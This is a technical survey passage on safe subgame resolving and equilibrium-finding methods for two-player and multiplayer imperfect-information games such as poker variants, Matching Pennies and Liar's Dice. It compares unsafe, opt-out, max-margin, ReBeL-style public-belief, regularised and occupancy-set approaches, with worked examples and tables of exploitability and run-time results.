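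### How exploitable were the recomputed strategies?

Burch and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They started with an almost exact equilibrium, discarded its second-round strategies and recomputed them. With the opt-out, exploitability kept falling towards zero as the computation ran longer. It levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand with the unsafe method, even though that method took its assumed probabilities from the original equilibrium.

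They also tried to improve a blueprint that treated some different cards as the same and had an exploitability of 0.382. Recomputing with the opt-out lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while the unsafe method left it at 0.39. But in matches against the original blueprint, the unsafe method won slightly more, by about 0.004 chips per hand, because it had correctly assumed how that opponent would play.

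Brown and Sandholm ran a larger comparison in 2017 on shortened forms of Texas hold'em. They first solved versions that grouped hands into "buckets". Then, just after the dealer revealed the flop (the first three public cards) or the turn (the fourth), they recomputed the strategy without the grouping. The table gives the combined strategies' exploitability in the ungrouped game, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The small and large flop games differ in how many bets they allow.

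| Method | Small flop, 30,000 buckets | Large flop, 200 | Large flop, 2,000 | Large flop, 30,000 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 9.1 | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Opt-out | 5.4 | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-based max-margin | 4.1 | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
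| Opt-out with estimated payoffs | 2.4 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Estimates, uncertainty and gifts | 2.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Brown and Sandholm tested nine combinations of game and grouping. The unsafe method did better than all three methods with a safety guarantee in eight of them. The exception was the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, where it did worse than the guaranteed methods and made the blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A program couldn't have predicted this from the other eight results.

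In the last two rows, the program records an estimate of what the opponent would earn if both players played well, rather than what the blueprint concedes. This loses the guarantee of doing at least as well as the blueprint, but a poor blueprint no longer limits the result. For max-margin solving in games without private actions, Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the right value, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level achievable by changing only the play in the subgames. The method in the last row also allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

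A second experiment let one player bet three quarters of the pot, a size that the other player's blueprint didn't include. The older approach of treating the bet as a similar one in the blueprint gave an exploitability of 1,465. Recomputing the strategy after each such bet reduced this to 150 with the opt-out and 119 with reach-based max-margin.

The unsafe method couldn't start after the bet because the blueprint gave no probability for that bet. Brown and Sandholm instead started it from the decision before the bet and recomputed the replies to every option. This took more work but gave an exploitability of 148. Their program Libratus recomputed its strategy in a similar way when it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

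### January 2026: which solution of the auxiliary game?

All solutions of an auxiliary game have the same value in that game, but Kubíček and colleagues show that they can differ greatly in the full game. In one of their examples, player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 for matching the choice, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting. The game's value is 0.5, but player 1's blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise picks heads, so its exploitability is 1.

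The blueprint earns 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails. With these recorded payoffs, the solutions to the opt-out version include both the blueprint and choosing heads and tails with equal probability, which is safe. The only max-margin solution is to choose heads with probability 3/4, which has an exploitability of 0.25. Max-margin aims to improve equally on both recorded payoffs, so its solution copies the blueprint's bias towards heads. Kubíček and colleagues use such cases to refute the common belief that max-margin is always at least as good as the opt-out version. They also show that in some games neither auxiliary game contains the best available continuation.

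The proposed remedy is an equilibrium refinement in which player 2 enters from every history with at least a small probability, which shrinks to zero. This rules out forfeiting in the example. But if both entries are equally likely, any mixture of heads and tails still satisfies the refinement, so the exploitability can be as high as 0.5. In the worked game with recorded payoffs of 0, the assumed probabilities only affect the choice between replies that are already safe, much as the minimum probabilities do in Selten's perturbed games.

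Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and the card game Goofspiel, with 45 blueprints for each. It more than halved exploitability in some cases. When the small probabilities followed the opponent's blueprint, the opt-out method performed about as well as unsafe solving while keeping its guarantee. The unsafe method did well with poor blueprints but worse with better ones. The refined solutions took more rounds to compute.

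### August 2026: re-solving with neural networks

These methods list every situation in the subgame, which is impossible in very large games. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) instead train a neural network further during play. A small temporary network learns when the opponent should enter the subgame or opt out, and another network generates possible situations to train on. The program never has to build the auxiliary game explicitly.

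They also study a different safeguard for unsafe solving, a penalty for moving away from a fixed strategy. If that strategy has exploitability ε and the penalty has strength η, solving the whole game gives an exploitability of at most

ε + M · √(4ε/η),

where M measures the size of the payoffs. With ε = 0.01, η = 1 and M = 1, the bound is 0.21. It doesn't carry over to the full game when the program recomputes only a subgame, although in practice a strong blueprint and a fixed penalty kept the strategy from moving far.

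In Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship, all the methods improved highly exploitable blueprints, and the opt-out method improved them most. But with the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, the opt-out method seemed to increase exploitability slightly. The guarantee holds only once training has converged, and the program used an estimate for the opt-out payoff.

In a larger version of Battleship, programs that trained during play won over 80% of matches against a blueprint given the same extra computing time. The unsafe method often did better than the opt-out in these large games, but the researchers could measure only match results, not exploitability.

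### November 2026: more than two players

With three or more players, the opt-out no longer guarantees safety. The two-player proof relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which player 1 changes strategy, wins 1 more from player 2 and loses 1 more to player 3. Player 1's total payoff is unchanged, and player 2's options are no better than before. But player 2 could now avoid a loss of 1 by deviating, so the three strategies no longer form an equilibrium.

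Li and Huang measure the largest amount that any one player could gain by deviating. They prove that recomputing one player's strategy raises this amount by no more than the sum of four terms:

- the payoff that player could have gained in the subgame by improving on the blueprint,
- the error in solving the subgame,
- the gains that the opponents can make there beyond what the blueprint gave them, and
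- the possible change in the players' total payoff, which is zero in poker without a house fee.

The program computes a version of this bound after each update and keeps the blueprint if the result is too high. Li and Huang counted an update as harmful if it raised the largest possible gain by more than 0.02 of the initial stake. With the standard opt-out method, 29% of updates were harmful in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc hold'em. The check rejected every harmful update, but it also rejected many harmless ones, accepting 41% of all updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc.

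In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took a median of about 27 seconds, while recomputing the strategy took 170 minutes. The proof covers programs that change one player's strategy at a time and solve the subgame to its end. Li and Huang describe the main open problem as extending the proof to programs that, like DeepStack, stop early and estimate the remaining values.

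## What changes if past decision rules are treated as public?

The opt-out protects a player without requiring any assumptions about the opponent's earlier choices. Other researchers instead assume that both players know every decision rule used so far. Each player can then calculate the occupancy state, so it becomes shared knowledge, like the state in Shapley's games.

### The assumption and the objection to it

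In 2016, Wiggers and colleagues used the assumption that past decision rules are public to apply results from a simpler class of games. They rewrote a zs-POSG as a game whose state is the pair of histories, whose actions are decision rules, and whose only observation is an empty signal. Ghosh and co-authors had already studied games in which the players share all observations and see each other's actions. Because the actions in the rewritten game are decision rules, those results apply only if each player sees the other's rules. Wiggers and colleagues justify this "by assuming rationality for both players". They conclude that even a game without a last stage has a value if both players use finite-state controllers, which are strategies with limited memory.

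Assuming that players are rational only weakly supports treating past decision rules as public, because a player can calculate what a rational opponent would do but can't check that the opponent is doing it.

Delage and colleagues object that public rules make sense for a team, whose members want to coordinate, but not for opponents, who want to deceive each other. Their own 2021 paper had used a similar device, in which each player publicly gave decision rules to an avatar that carried them out without reporting what it saw.

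Most of the 2016 results still hold when past decision rules are secret, including the value at each occupancy state, the Bellman equation, and the concavity and convexity of the value function. But the later proofs cover only finite-horizon games, so they don't replace the result about games without a last stage.

### Announcing probabilities to a referee

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains public rules with a card game. Each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Both players then update their beliefs about both cards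 by Bayes' rule.

Nothing is private in the modified game. The public observations and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, describe the situation completely. A single move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

A *public belief state* is the probability distribution over hidden states and both players' histories, given the announced rules and the public observations. If there are no public observations, it is the same as the occupancy state. In the *public belief game*, players take turns announcing decision rules, and a strategy assigns a rule to every public belief state.

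In the worked game with L, R1 and R2, if player 2 announces any chance of playing R1 or R2, player 1 knows the probabilities and therefore the best reply to "right". Player 2 therefore announces L, and the value is still 0.

The referee enforces the announcement, but the original game has no referee, so player 2 can play R1 even though player 1 expects L.

### Correct values, exploitable strategies

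Sokota and colleagues prove that the public belief game always has the same value as the original game. They take an equilibrium of the original game and have each player announce the decision rules from its equilibrium strategy, whatever the current belief is. Since neither strategy reacts to the announcements, an opponent who hears them or announces different rules can do no better than in the original game. The two strategies are therefore also an equilibrium of the public belief game, and all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value.

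Sokota and colleagues convert a strategy for the public game into one for the original game by starting at the initial belief, following both players' announcements and copying the instruction at each history that can occur. They fill in any remaining histories arbitrarily. In the worked game, the history "right" is one of these.

The result can be as exploitable as the game permits, even if no history is missing. Sokota and colleagues show this with a rigged form of Matching Pennies:

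1. Player 1 secretly makes the game fair or rigs it.
2. Player 2 opts out for a payoff of 0, or picks heads or tails.
3. Player 1 picks heads or tails without seeing player 2's choice. If player 2 is in, player 1 wins 1 in a rigged game. In a fair game, player 1 wins 1 if the sides differ and loses 1 if they match.

The value is 0, because player 2 can always opt out. In one equilibrium of the public game, player 1 announces a fair game, player 2 announces heads and tails with equal probability, and player 1 then announces heads. Player 1 has no reason to announce a rigged game, because player 2 would hear this and opt out. Player 2 has no reason to favour heads, because player 1 would hear that and pick tails.

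Without announcements, both strategies fail. Player 2 never opts out, so player 1 can rig the game and win 1 every time. Player 1 always makes the game fair and picks heads, so player 2 can pick heads and win 1 every time.

Economists call the two-step case a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In a zero-sum game the leader's strategy is safe, but the follower's can usually be exploited. In longer games like these, a player can be the follower at one step and the leader at another.

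### How ReBeL searches

Brown and colleagues built a program called ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning) that trains by playing the public belief game against itself. It repeats these steps until the game ends:

1. It builds a tree of the next few actions from the current public belief state.
2. It runs T rounds of CFR on the tree. In each round, the players' current rules produce a belief at the end of every branch, and a neural network estimates what each player would earn from there with each possible history.
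3. It averages the resulting values at the top of the tree and adds them to the network's training data.
4. It picks one round at random, follows that round's rules to the end of a branch and starts again from the belief there.

During training, one player sometimes acts at random, so that the network also learns about beliefs outside the predicted play.

The estimates have to change from round to round. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and each choice earns 0 on average. If the program fixed the value after each choice at 0, every mixture would look equally good. It finds the equilibrium mixture only because the value after a choice depends on how often the player makes it.

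During a real match, the opponent doesn't announce its decision rules, so ReBeL doesn't know the public belief state. Searching from the belief it has calculated would be unsafe subgame solving. For example, if ReBeL plays second in this game and has calculated that the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2, it may always choose paper. An opponent who knows this will choose scissors and win 2 every time.

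### Why a random round restores the guarantee

ReBeL addresses this by repeating the training procedure during play. It picks a random round of its last search and acts as if both players were using that round's rules. Its reply may be unsafe in any given match, but the opponent doesn't know which round it picked, so they face the average of its replies.

In the worked game, let player 2 update by regret, as in CFR, while player 1 gives the best reply to each round's probabilities.

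| Round | Player 2's probabilities of L, R1 and R2 | Player 1's best reply to "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | b |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.85, 0 | a |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 | a |
| 4 | 0.41, 0.59, 0 | a |
| 5 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.13 | a |
| 6 | 0.42, 0.29, 0.29 | b |

The best reply in rounds 7 to 10 is again *a*. Each of these replies is unsafe, but a player who draws one of the ten rounds at random and plays that round's reply picks *a* with probability 0.8, which is safe.

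The average must approach the safe range, although it doesn't equal 0.8 after every round. In each round, player 1 plays a best reply to player 2's probabilities and so earns at least the game value v. By the earlier regret argument for CFR, player 1's average reply earns at least v − ε against every fixed choice by player 2, where ε is player 2's average regret.

This argument also covers rounds in which player 2 picks L with certainty. Player 1's reply to "right" is then arbitrary, but the solver still uses it to calculate what player 2 would have gained from R1 or R2. The argument works only if player 1 would use the same reply in a match.

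Brown and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a value network with error at most δ. They state the result as a (δC₁ + δC₂/√T)-equilibrium, where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. The δ in the second term is probably a misprint, because with it a perfect network would make even a single round of search exact.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. In three versions of Liar's Dice, ReBeL's exploitability, averaged over the two players, was at most 0.015, 0.024 and 0.017. CFR on the whole game reached 0.001 or 0.002 with the same number of rounds, but it becomes impractical as games grow.

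ReBeL depends on players having much of their information in common. Its network's input grows with the number of histories consistent with the public observations, and Brown and colleagues name Recon Chess, where players have little common knowledge, as a game ReBeL cannot handle. If all observations are private, as in many zs-POSGs, the input must cover every history of the stage.

Sokota and colleagues add that once the program has found a solution, it must follow it to the end of the searched tree without replanning, and that it must use as many rounds in a match as it did in training.

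### Making each solution unique

Instead of random rounds, Sokota and colleagues use regularisation, the small bonus for randomising described earlier. At every choice, each player receives α times the *entropy* of their action probabilities,

H(d) = −the sum over a of d(a) · log d(a),

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Earlier work by Perolat and co-authors shows that, for any α above 0, the modified game and every game remaining within it have a unique equilibrium.

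In their main theorem, Sokota and colleagues prove that, for any change of payoffs with this property, the strategies read from an equilibrium of the modified public game form the equilibrium of the modified original game. The proof works forwards from the first rule announced, which must belong to an equilibrium of the whole game. Uniqueness then forces each later rule to agree with that equilibrium.

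An earlier example in which a bonus favoured an unsafe reply to "right" gave the bonus to player 1 alone. When both players receive it, player 2 also gives R1 and R2 some probability. Player 1 then has a definite belief after "right" and a reason to prefer one reply. Solving the modified worked game gives these results, with exploitability measured in the original game:

| α | Player 2's probabilities of L, R1 and R2 | Player 1's probability of a after "right" | Player 1's exploitability | Player 2's exploitability |
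|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.718 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.76, 0.15, 0.09 | 0.795 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | Almost 1, then about 3 and 2 in a billion | 0.7996 | 0 | Almost 0 |

As α shrinks, player 1's reply approaches 0.8. But at α = 0.01, "right" has a probability of about five in a billion, so a solver that checks only the total payoff would accept almost any reply to it. The solver has to optimise the reply at each history separately.

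Sokota and colleagues also prove a general bound. If the bonus is entropy and no choice has more than n actions, the average of the two players' exploitabilities in the original game is at most

α · T · log n,

where T is the number of steps. For the worked game, with two steps and at most three actions, this gives 2.2, 0.22 and 0.022 for the three values of α. The actual averages are much lower.

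The bonus also makes a player's rule a continuous function of the belief, which helps a neural network to learn it. In two-stage Matching Pennies without the bonus, player 2's best probability of heads jumps from 1 to 0 as player 1's probability p passes 1/2. With the bonus, it is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(2(2p − 1)/α)),

which falls smoothly. If a solver returns p = 0.51 and α is 0.1, then q is 0.40 and player 2's exploitability is 0.20, instead of 1 without the bonus.

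In experiments, Sokota and colleagues solved the public versions of the modified rock-paper-scissors and of Kuhn poker. Without a bonus, the strategies stayed highly exploitable in the original games, although in rock-paper-scissors their exploitability in the public game fell towards zero. A fixed bonus lowered exploitability in the original games to a constant above zero. Gradually reducing the bonus brought that exploitability towards zero in both games. These games have at most three steps, and the solver updated the rule at every history using exact values.

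### Does the regularised game recover an equilibrium?

Escudie and colleagues wrote in 2026 that regularisation offers "no guarantee of value preservation or exact equilibrium recovery" in the original game.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the public game without a bonus has the same value as the original game. With a bonus, the bound on exploitability also keeps the payoff between the two strategies within 2α · T · log n of that value. The same bound rules out high exploitability when α is small and the solution is exact.

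Escudie and colleagues are right about exact equilibria. For a fixed α, the solution is generally only close to an equilibrium. In the worked game, player 2 always picks L in every equilibrium, but at α = 0.1 player 2 picks it only about three quarters of the time. The bound implies that exact solutions for smaller and smaller α approach the set of equilibria. It doesn't guarantee that a solver will stay close to those solutions as it reduces α, and Sokota and colleagues support that claim only with experiments.

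Approximate solutions are a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes that the solver has found the exact equilibrium of the modified public game. In the two-stage Matching Pennies example, with p = 0.51 but α = 0.01, player 1's rule is within 0.014 of optimal in the modified public game, but player 2 replies by picking heads with probability 0.02, which has an exploitability of 0.96. A smaller bonus brings the exact solution closer to an equilibrium but makes later rules more sensitive to errors in earlier ones.

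## Can a player plan without assuming what the opponent did?

A player always knows their own past decision rules but can't observe the opponent's. Escudie and colleagues' 2025 method therefore has each player track an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own rules, instead of the planner's single predicted state.

### How an occupancy set changes

Player 1's occupancy set, X1, starts with σ₀ as its only member. When player 1 chooses a rule d1, the next set is

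next X1 = all states T(σ, d1, d2), for every σ in X1 and every rule d2 that player 2 could use.

This update doesn't use player 2's actual choices. Player 2 has a set X2 that changes in the same way. Neither set depends on the other player's choices, so Escudie and colleagues call the new game *transition-independent*.

Player 1 can't calculate the expected reward at a stage, because it depends on player 2's rules. The new game therefore has a single payoff at the end,

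final payoff = min over σ in X1 of g(σ),

where g(σ) is the expected total reward of the play that led to σ. For player 2, the minimum becomes a maximum. Adding up the worst reward at each stage would be too pessimistic, since no single opponent strategy need be the worst at every stage.

The true occupancy state is the only one that belongs to both sets. In two-stage Matching Pennies, suppose player 1 picks heads with probability p = 1/2. At t = 1, player 1's set contains only the state with p = 1/2, because player 2 has had no effective choice yet. Player 2's set contains the states for every p from 0 to 1. Player 2 doesn't know that the true state is the one with p = 1/2, so player 2 has to plan for the whole set.

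Each player now has a one-player problem. For player 1, its Bellman equation is

V1(X1) = max over d1 of V1(next X1),

with no minimum until the final payoff.

### The safe interval in the worked game

In the game with L, R1 and R2, player 1's set at t = 1 contains every mixture of player 2's three choices, so player 1's next rule must specify a reply to "right". The worst state in the set is always at a corner, where player 2 makes one of the three choices for certain. If player 1 picks a with probability p after "right", the worst-case final payoff is the smallest of 0, 4p − 3 and 5 − 6p. It reaches its maximum of 0 exactly when p is from 3/4 to 5/6 inclusive, and these are the safe replies.

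The same method corrects the unsafe rule in two-stage Matching Pennies, because player 2 has to choose a single q to use against every p and so picks q = 1/2.

Escudie and colleagues also prove a link between a set's value and the central planner's values:

V1(X1) = min over σ in X1 of [g(σ) + γᵗ · V*ₜ(σ)].

At t = 1 in the worked game, this minimum is 0 and occurs at the state where L is certain. That state is enough to find the value of the set but not the rule, because the worst state depends on p. When p is below 3/4, the worst state is the one where R1 is certain, and when p is above 5/6, it is the one where R2 is certain. A player who considers only the state where L is certain therefore misses the two constraints that determine p.

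### Three tests for a lossless reduction

Escudie and colleagues take their three tests for a lossless reduction from a 2023 paper by Sina Sanjari, Tamer Başar and Serdar Yüksel. The new game must preserve payoffs, equilibria and what each player can observe.

The 2025 reduction passes these tests, and the proof is short. A policy in the new game assigns a decision rule to each occupancy set. A player's sets depend only on that player's own rules, so the policy produces the same sequence of rules whatever the opponent does, and this sequence is an ordinary strategy. Conversely, any ordinary strategy defines a policy that uses its rules in order. Matching pairs of strategies produce the same occupancy states and rewards in both games, so their payoffs are equal. A deviation that is profitable in one game is therefore profitable in the other, so the equilibria correspond. The players have the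 same decision rules as in the original game, and neither sees the occupancy state.

The 2025 paper at one point requires a one-to-one match between equilibria. In their 2026 paper on the sequential approach, Escudie and colleagues require only that the match cover every original equilibrium, which fits the proof better. A policy assigns rules even to sets that its own earlier rules never lead to, so many policies can produce the same strategy.

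Escudie and colleagues argue that the occupancy Markov game and public-belief games fail the test on equilibria because they let player 2 react to p in two-stage Matching Pennies. The 2025 reduction excludes plans that react to p because player 2's occupancy set is the same for every p.

This objection doesn't affect the central planner's value equation, which the 2025 solver still uses. The main gain from occupancy sets is a Bellman equation that lets one player choose each decision rule without knowing the opponent's.

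### The cost of planning for a whole set

An occupancy set usually contains infinitely many states. The worst final payoff always occurs at a corner, but each of player 2's deterministic plans can give a different corner. If player 2 has three actions and two observations, there are 27 such plans for two stages, about 14 million for four stages and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five, even if we count only instructions for situations that the plan itself could lead to.

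The solver therefore does most of its computation at single occupancy states. It uses *point-based value iteration* (PBVI), a method that Joelle Pineau and co-authors developed for problems with one decision-maker. PBVI samples some states, works backwards to improve the value estimates there, then adds more samples and repeats.

The solver stores a set of linear functions for each player 1 strategy it finds, with one function for each response by player 2. To value the strategy at an occupancy state, it takes the lowest function value at each of player 2's histories and averages these values. The functions take the conditional probabilities of states and player 1's histories as inputs, so the solver can apply them directly when these probabilities change, without subtracting a penalty as Delage and colleagues' solver does.

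In practice, the 2025 solver keeps only the responses that are worst at its sampled points. At other points, it may miss a more damaging response and overestimate the strategy's value, so its exploitability guarantee depends on how closely the samples cover the reachable distributions. Two of the solver's three versions also discard stored functions or sampled points to save time, which weakens the guarantee.

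### Where the extraction loses the safe reply

A linear program improves the strategy at each sampled state by mixing stored continuations. Escudie and colleagues give two forms of this program, and the worked game shows that they can differ.

Suppose the solver has stored "always a" and "always b" for t = 1. In the first program, player 2 can choose a different action against each stored strategy, as if player 2 knew which strategy player 1 was using. Player 2 picks R2 against a and R1 against b, so no mixture is worth more than −1. In the second program, which is in an appendix, player 2 must choose one action against the whole mixture. The constraints are then those of the sequence form, with the weight on "always a" in place of p, so the value is 0 and the weight must lie between 3/4 and 5/6.

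The second program has therefore found a safe reply to "right" at t = 0, while player 2 can still choose R1 or R2. The extraction procedure described earlier follows player 2's most damaging response, L, to a state where "right" has probability zero, so it discards that reply. Carrying the mixture forward, as Delage and colleagues' solver does, would preserve it.

### The 2025 results

Escudie and colleagues tested the three versions on eight games, with a two-hour limit. At horizon 7, the version with the most reliable results had an exploitability of at most 0.04 in all five games they tried. Beyond horizon 3, Delage and colleagues' HSVI solver finished only Matching Pennies. At horizon 7, CFR+ ran out of memory in every game except Matching Pennies.

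Escudie and colleagues write that at least one of their versions significantly outperformed both rivals on every benchmark. The results on the smaller games don't support this. In Matching Pennies at horizon 4, for example, their best version, HSVI and CFR+ all had an exploitability of 0.01.

The results for one pursuit game, with rewards from −100 to 0 per stage, show that the computed value can be only loosely connected to the quality of a strategy.

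| Horizon | Version | Computed value | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No pruning | −22 | 0.92 |
| 3 | First pruned version | −41 | 3.86 |
| 3 | Second pruned version | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | No pruning | 0 | 95 |
| 4 | First pruned version | −6 | 9 |
| 4 | Second pruned version | 0 | 6 |

At horizon 3, the game's value is 0, so the first two computed values are far too low, but the strategies are close to safe. At horizon 4, the exploitability of 95 could be explained by missing responses in the stored functions or by missing instructions in the extracted strategy. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

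### Splitting each update into two

The 2025 linear program becomes very large, because it combines player 1's rule, every stored strategy and every action and observation of player 2. In the paper they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Escudie and colleagues split the calculation into two steps. The planner first chooses d1 and forms an intermediate occupancy state that includes player 1's action:

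σ′(s, h1, h2, a1) = σ(s, h1, h2) · d1(a1 given h1).

The planner then chooses d2, and the stage's reward and new observations follow. The players still act at the same time during play. The value doesn't change, because the original Bellman equation already takes the maximum over d1 before the minimum over d2.

The solver works backwards, using two kinds of linear program. The first mixes the stored continuations against player 2's most damaging action at each history. The second, smaller program chooses player 1's rule against one stored set of responses at a time, and the solver keeps the best result. Only the first has to include all of player 2's actions and observations.

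The size of both programs is polynomial in the number of histories, actions, observations and stored functions. A program with one constraint for each deterministic decision rule of player 2 would instead need 729 constraints for six histories with three actions each, and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ for 36 histories. The number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon, so long games remain hard to solve.

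They don't close the gap in the strategy either. The paper's abstract describes direct extraction of safe strategies, but the method still uses the 2025 extraction procedure. After L, the new program for player 1's rule still allows any reply to "right".

The table compares the sequential method with the 2025 method. "MABC" is the broadcast-channel game.

| Game | Horizon | Sequential: time | Sequential: exploitability | 2025 method: time | 2025 method: exploitability |
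|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 264 s | 0.00 | 485 s | 0.02 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 287 s | 0.02 | 7,648 s | 0.05 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 12 | 782 s | 0.02 | Timed out | – |
| Adversarial Tiger | 14 | 1,840 s | 0.18 | Timed out | – |
| MABC | 7 | 178 s | 0.00 | 3,298 s | 0.04 |
| MABC | 10 | 1,377 s | 0.05 | Timed out | – |
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 27 s | 0.00 | 5 s | 0.00 |
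| Recycling Robot | 10 | 1,616 s | 0.00 | 23,798 s | 0.05 |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 450 s | 0.08 | 1,685 s | 0.06 |
| Competitive Tiger | 10 | 847 s | 0.03 | Timed out | – |

The sequential method was about 27 times as fast as the older method on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, but less than twice as fast at horizon 7. It was slower on short versions of Recycling Robot. On Competitive Tiger, its exploitability was higher than the older method's at horizons 4, 5 and 7. Horizon 7 was the longest version of that game that both methods finished, so the result is an exception to Escudie and colleagues' statement that the sequential method's exploitability was never higher at the largest horizons.

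On Adversarial Tiger, exploitability rose from 0.02 at horizon 12 to 0.18 at horizon 14. Delage and colleagues' target was 1% of the horizon times the range of rewards, which would be 0.28 here, so the result is still within it. But a ninefold increase over two stages suggests that the samples no longer covered the game well.

The comparison with CFR+ is less informative. CFR+ ran out of memory on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 7, but Escudie and colleagues call their implementation of CFR+ "naive". A later version that merges equivalent histories solved the same game at horizon 10, so the memory problem was not inherent in CFR+.

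### Keeping one strategy for each player

In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues published *Conservative Policy Iteration* (CPI), which stores one full strategy for each player instead of a growing collection. Each round has four steps:

1. CPI follows both current strategies from σ₀ and records the occupancy state at each stage.
2. Working backwards, it finds an improved rule for each player at each of these states. It assumes that this player will keep their current later rules and that the opponent will respond as well as possible from then on.
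3. It moves the average rule part of the way towards the improved rule: new average = (1 − α) · old average + α · improved rule.
4. It mixes in an exploratory rule with a small probability ε, so that no action has probability zero.

Both α and ε shrink over time. Keeping a single strategy makes each linear program smaller than in the 2025 method by a factor equal to the number of strategies that method stores.

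CPI averages action probabilities directly at each history, while CFR averages realisation weights, so the regret argument for CFR doesn't apply to CPI, which needs its own proof. Escudie and colleagues state that the strategies converge to the set of equilibria with probability 1 if the values of α have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. The result also requires exact local updates, sufficient coverage and several regularity conditions. It gives no upper bound on exploitability after a fixed number of rounds.

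They also state that the player-specific game behind these updates is "not a strict lossless reduction". When CPI evaluates player 1's strategy, the opponent in this game can respond to a conditional probability distribution that depends on player 1's past rules, which a real player 2 doesn't see. The calculation gives the correct security level for player 1's strategy, but the opponent is a virtual player whose responses don't form a strategy for player 2.

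### What exploration does in the worked game

To evaluate player 1's strategy, CPI updates the probabilities of states and player 1's histories, given player 2's action and observation. If Bayes' rule gives 0/0, CPI substitutes an arbitrary distribution. This kind of zero probability is harmless because the calculation already assumes that player 2 took the action, so the observation has probability zero only if the game or player 1's own rules exclude it. The arbitrary distribution therefore has no weight in the result.

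The problem arises in the second step, where player 2's current strategy determines how much weight each of player 2's histories gets. Without exploration, R1 and R2 would get no weight once player 2 had settled on L. Exploration keeps them in, but their weights then depend partly on the exploratory rule.

Suppose CPI starts with equal probabilities for every action, explores all actions equally and computes each update exactly. At t = 0, player 2's best choice against an opponent who responds well is L, so the improved rule is L in every round. The probability left on R1 and R2 comes only from the starting rule and exploration, so the two stay equally likely. Player 1's best reply to "right" is therefore b in every round. As the rounds continue, player 1's strategy approaches "always b", which has an exploitability of 3.

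This is the same failure as with fixed, equal mistakes. Exploration guarantees that player 1 has an instruction, but it doesn't let player 2 move towards R1 when player 1 relies on b.

The example also casts doubt on the convergence theorem, unless its regularity conditions exclude such games. According to the proof, if a player can still improve their strategy, an update at some stage will find an improvement. But when player 2 always picks L and player 1 always picks b after "right", no update finds one, because L is already player 2's best choice against a good reply from player 1, and every reply to "right" gives player 1 the same payoff against L. In practice, a solver that misses some of player 1's possible responses could behave differently, because player 2 might then try R1 or R2.

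Escudie and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem for turn-taking games in an appendix. For Kuhn poker, they change the linear program to allow for deviations at earlier stages, and they report that an early version of the code approached the expected equilibrium. They consider the change unnecessary when players move simultaneously. But their definition of a zs-POSG also covers games in which some actions have no effect, including the worked game.

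### CPI on the benchmarks

The table gives the time and exploitability that Escudie and colleagues report for CPI, the 2025 method and the CFR+ version that merges equivalent histories.

| Game | Horizon | CPI | 2025 method | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABC | 10 | 100 s, 0.01 | 637 s, 0.01 | 380 s, 0.02 |
| MABC | 100 | 1,920 s, 0.03 | Timed out | 10,042 s, 0.2 |
| Matching Pennies | 50 | 217 s, 0 | Timed out | 718 s, 0.03 |
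| Recycling Robot | 10 | 505 s, 0.07 | 3,232 s, 0.06 | 1,249 s, 0.15 |
| Recycling Robot | 100 | 4,180 s, 0.68 | Timed out | 13,087 s, 2 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 824 s, 0.24 | 956 s, 0.18 | 3,901 s, 0.3 |

CPI could handle much longer horizons than the 2025 method, although its strategies were slightly more exploitable on Recycling Robot and Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10. The CFR+ times include measuring exploitability, which CPI estimates during its normal updates. Without that measurement, CFR+ was faster than CPI on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, taking 556 seconds. Escudie and colleagues note that the exploitability figures are approximate.

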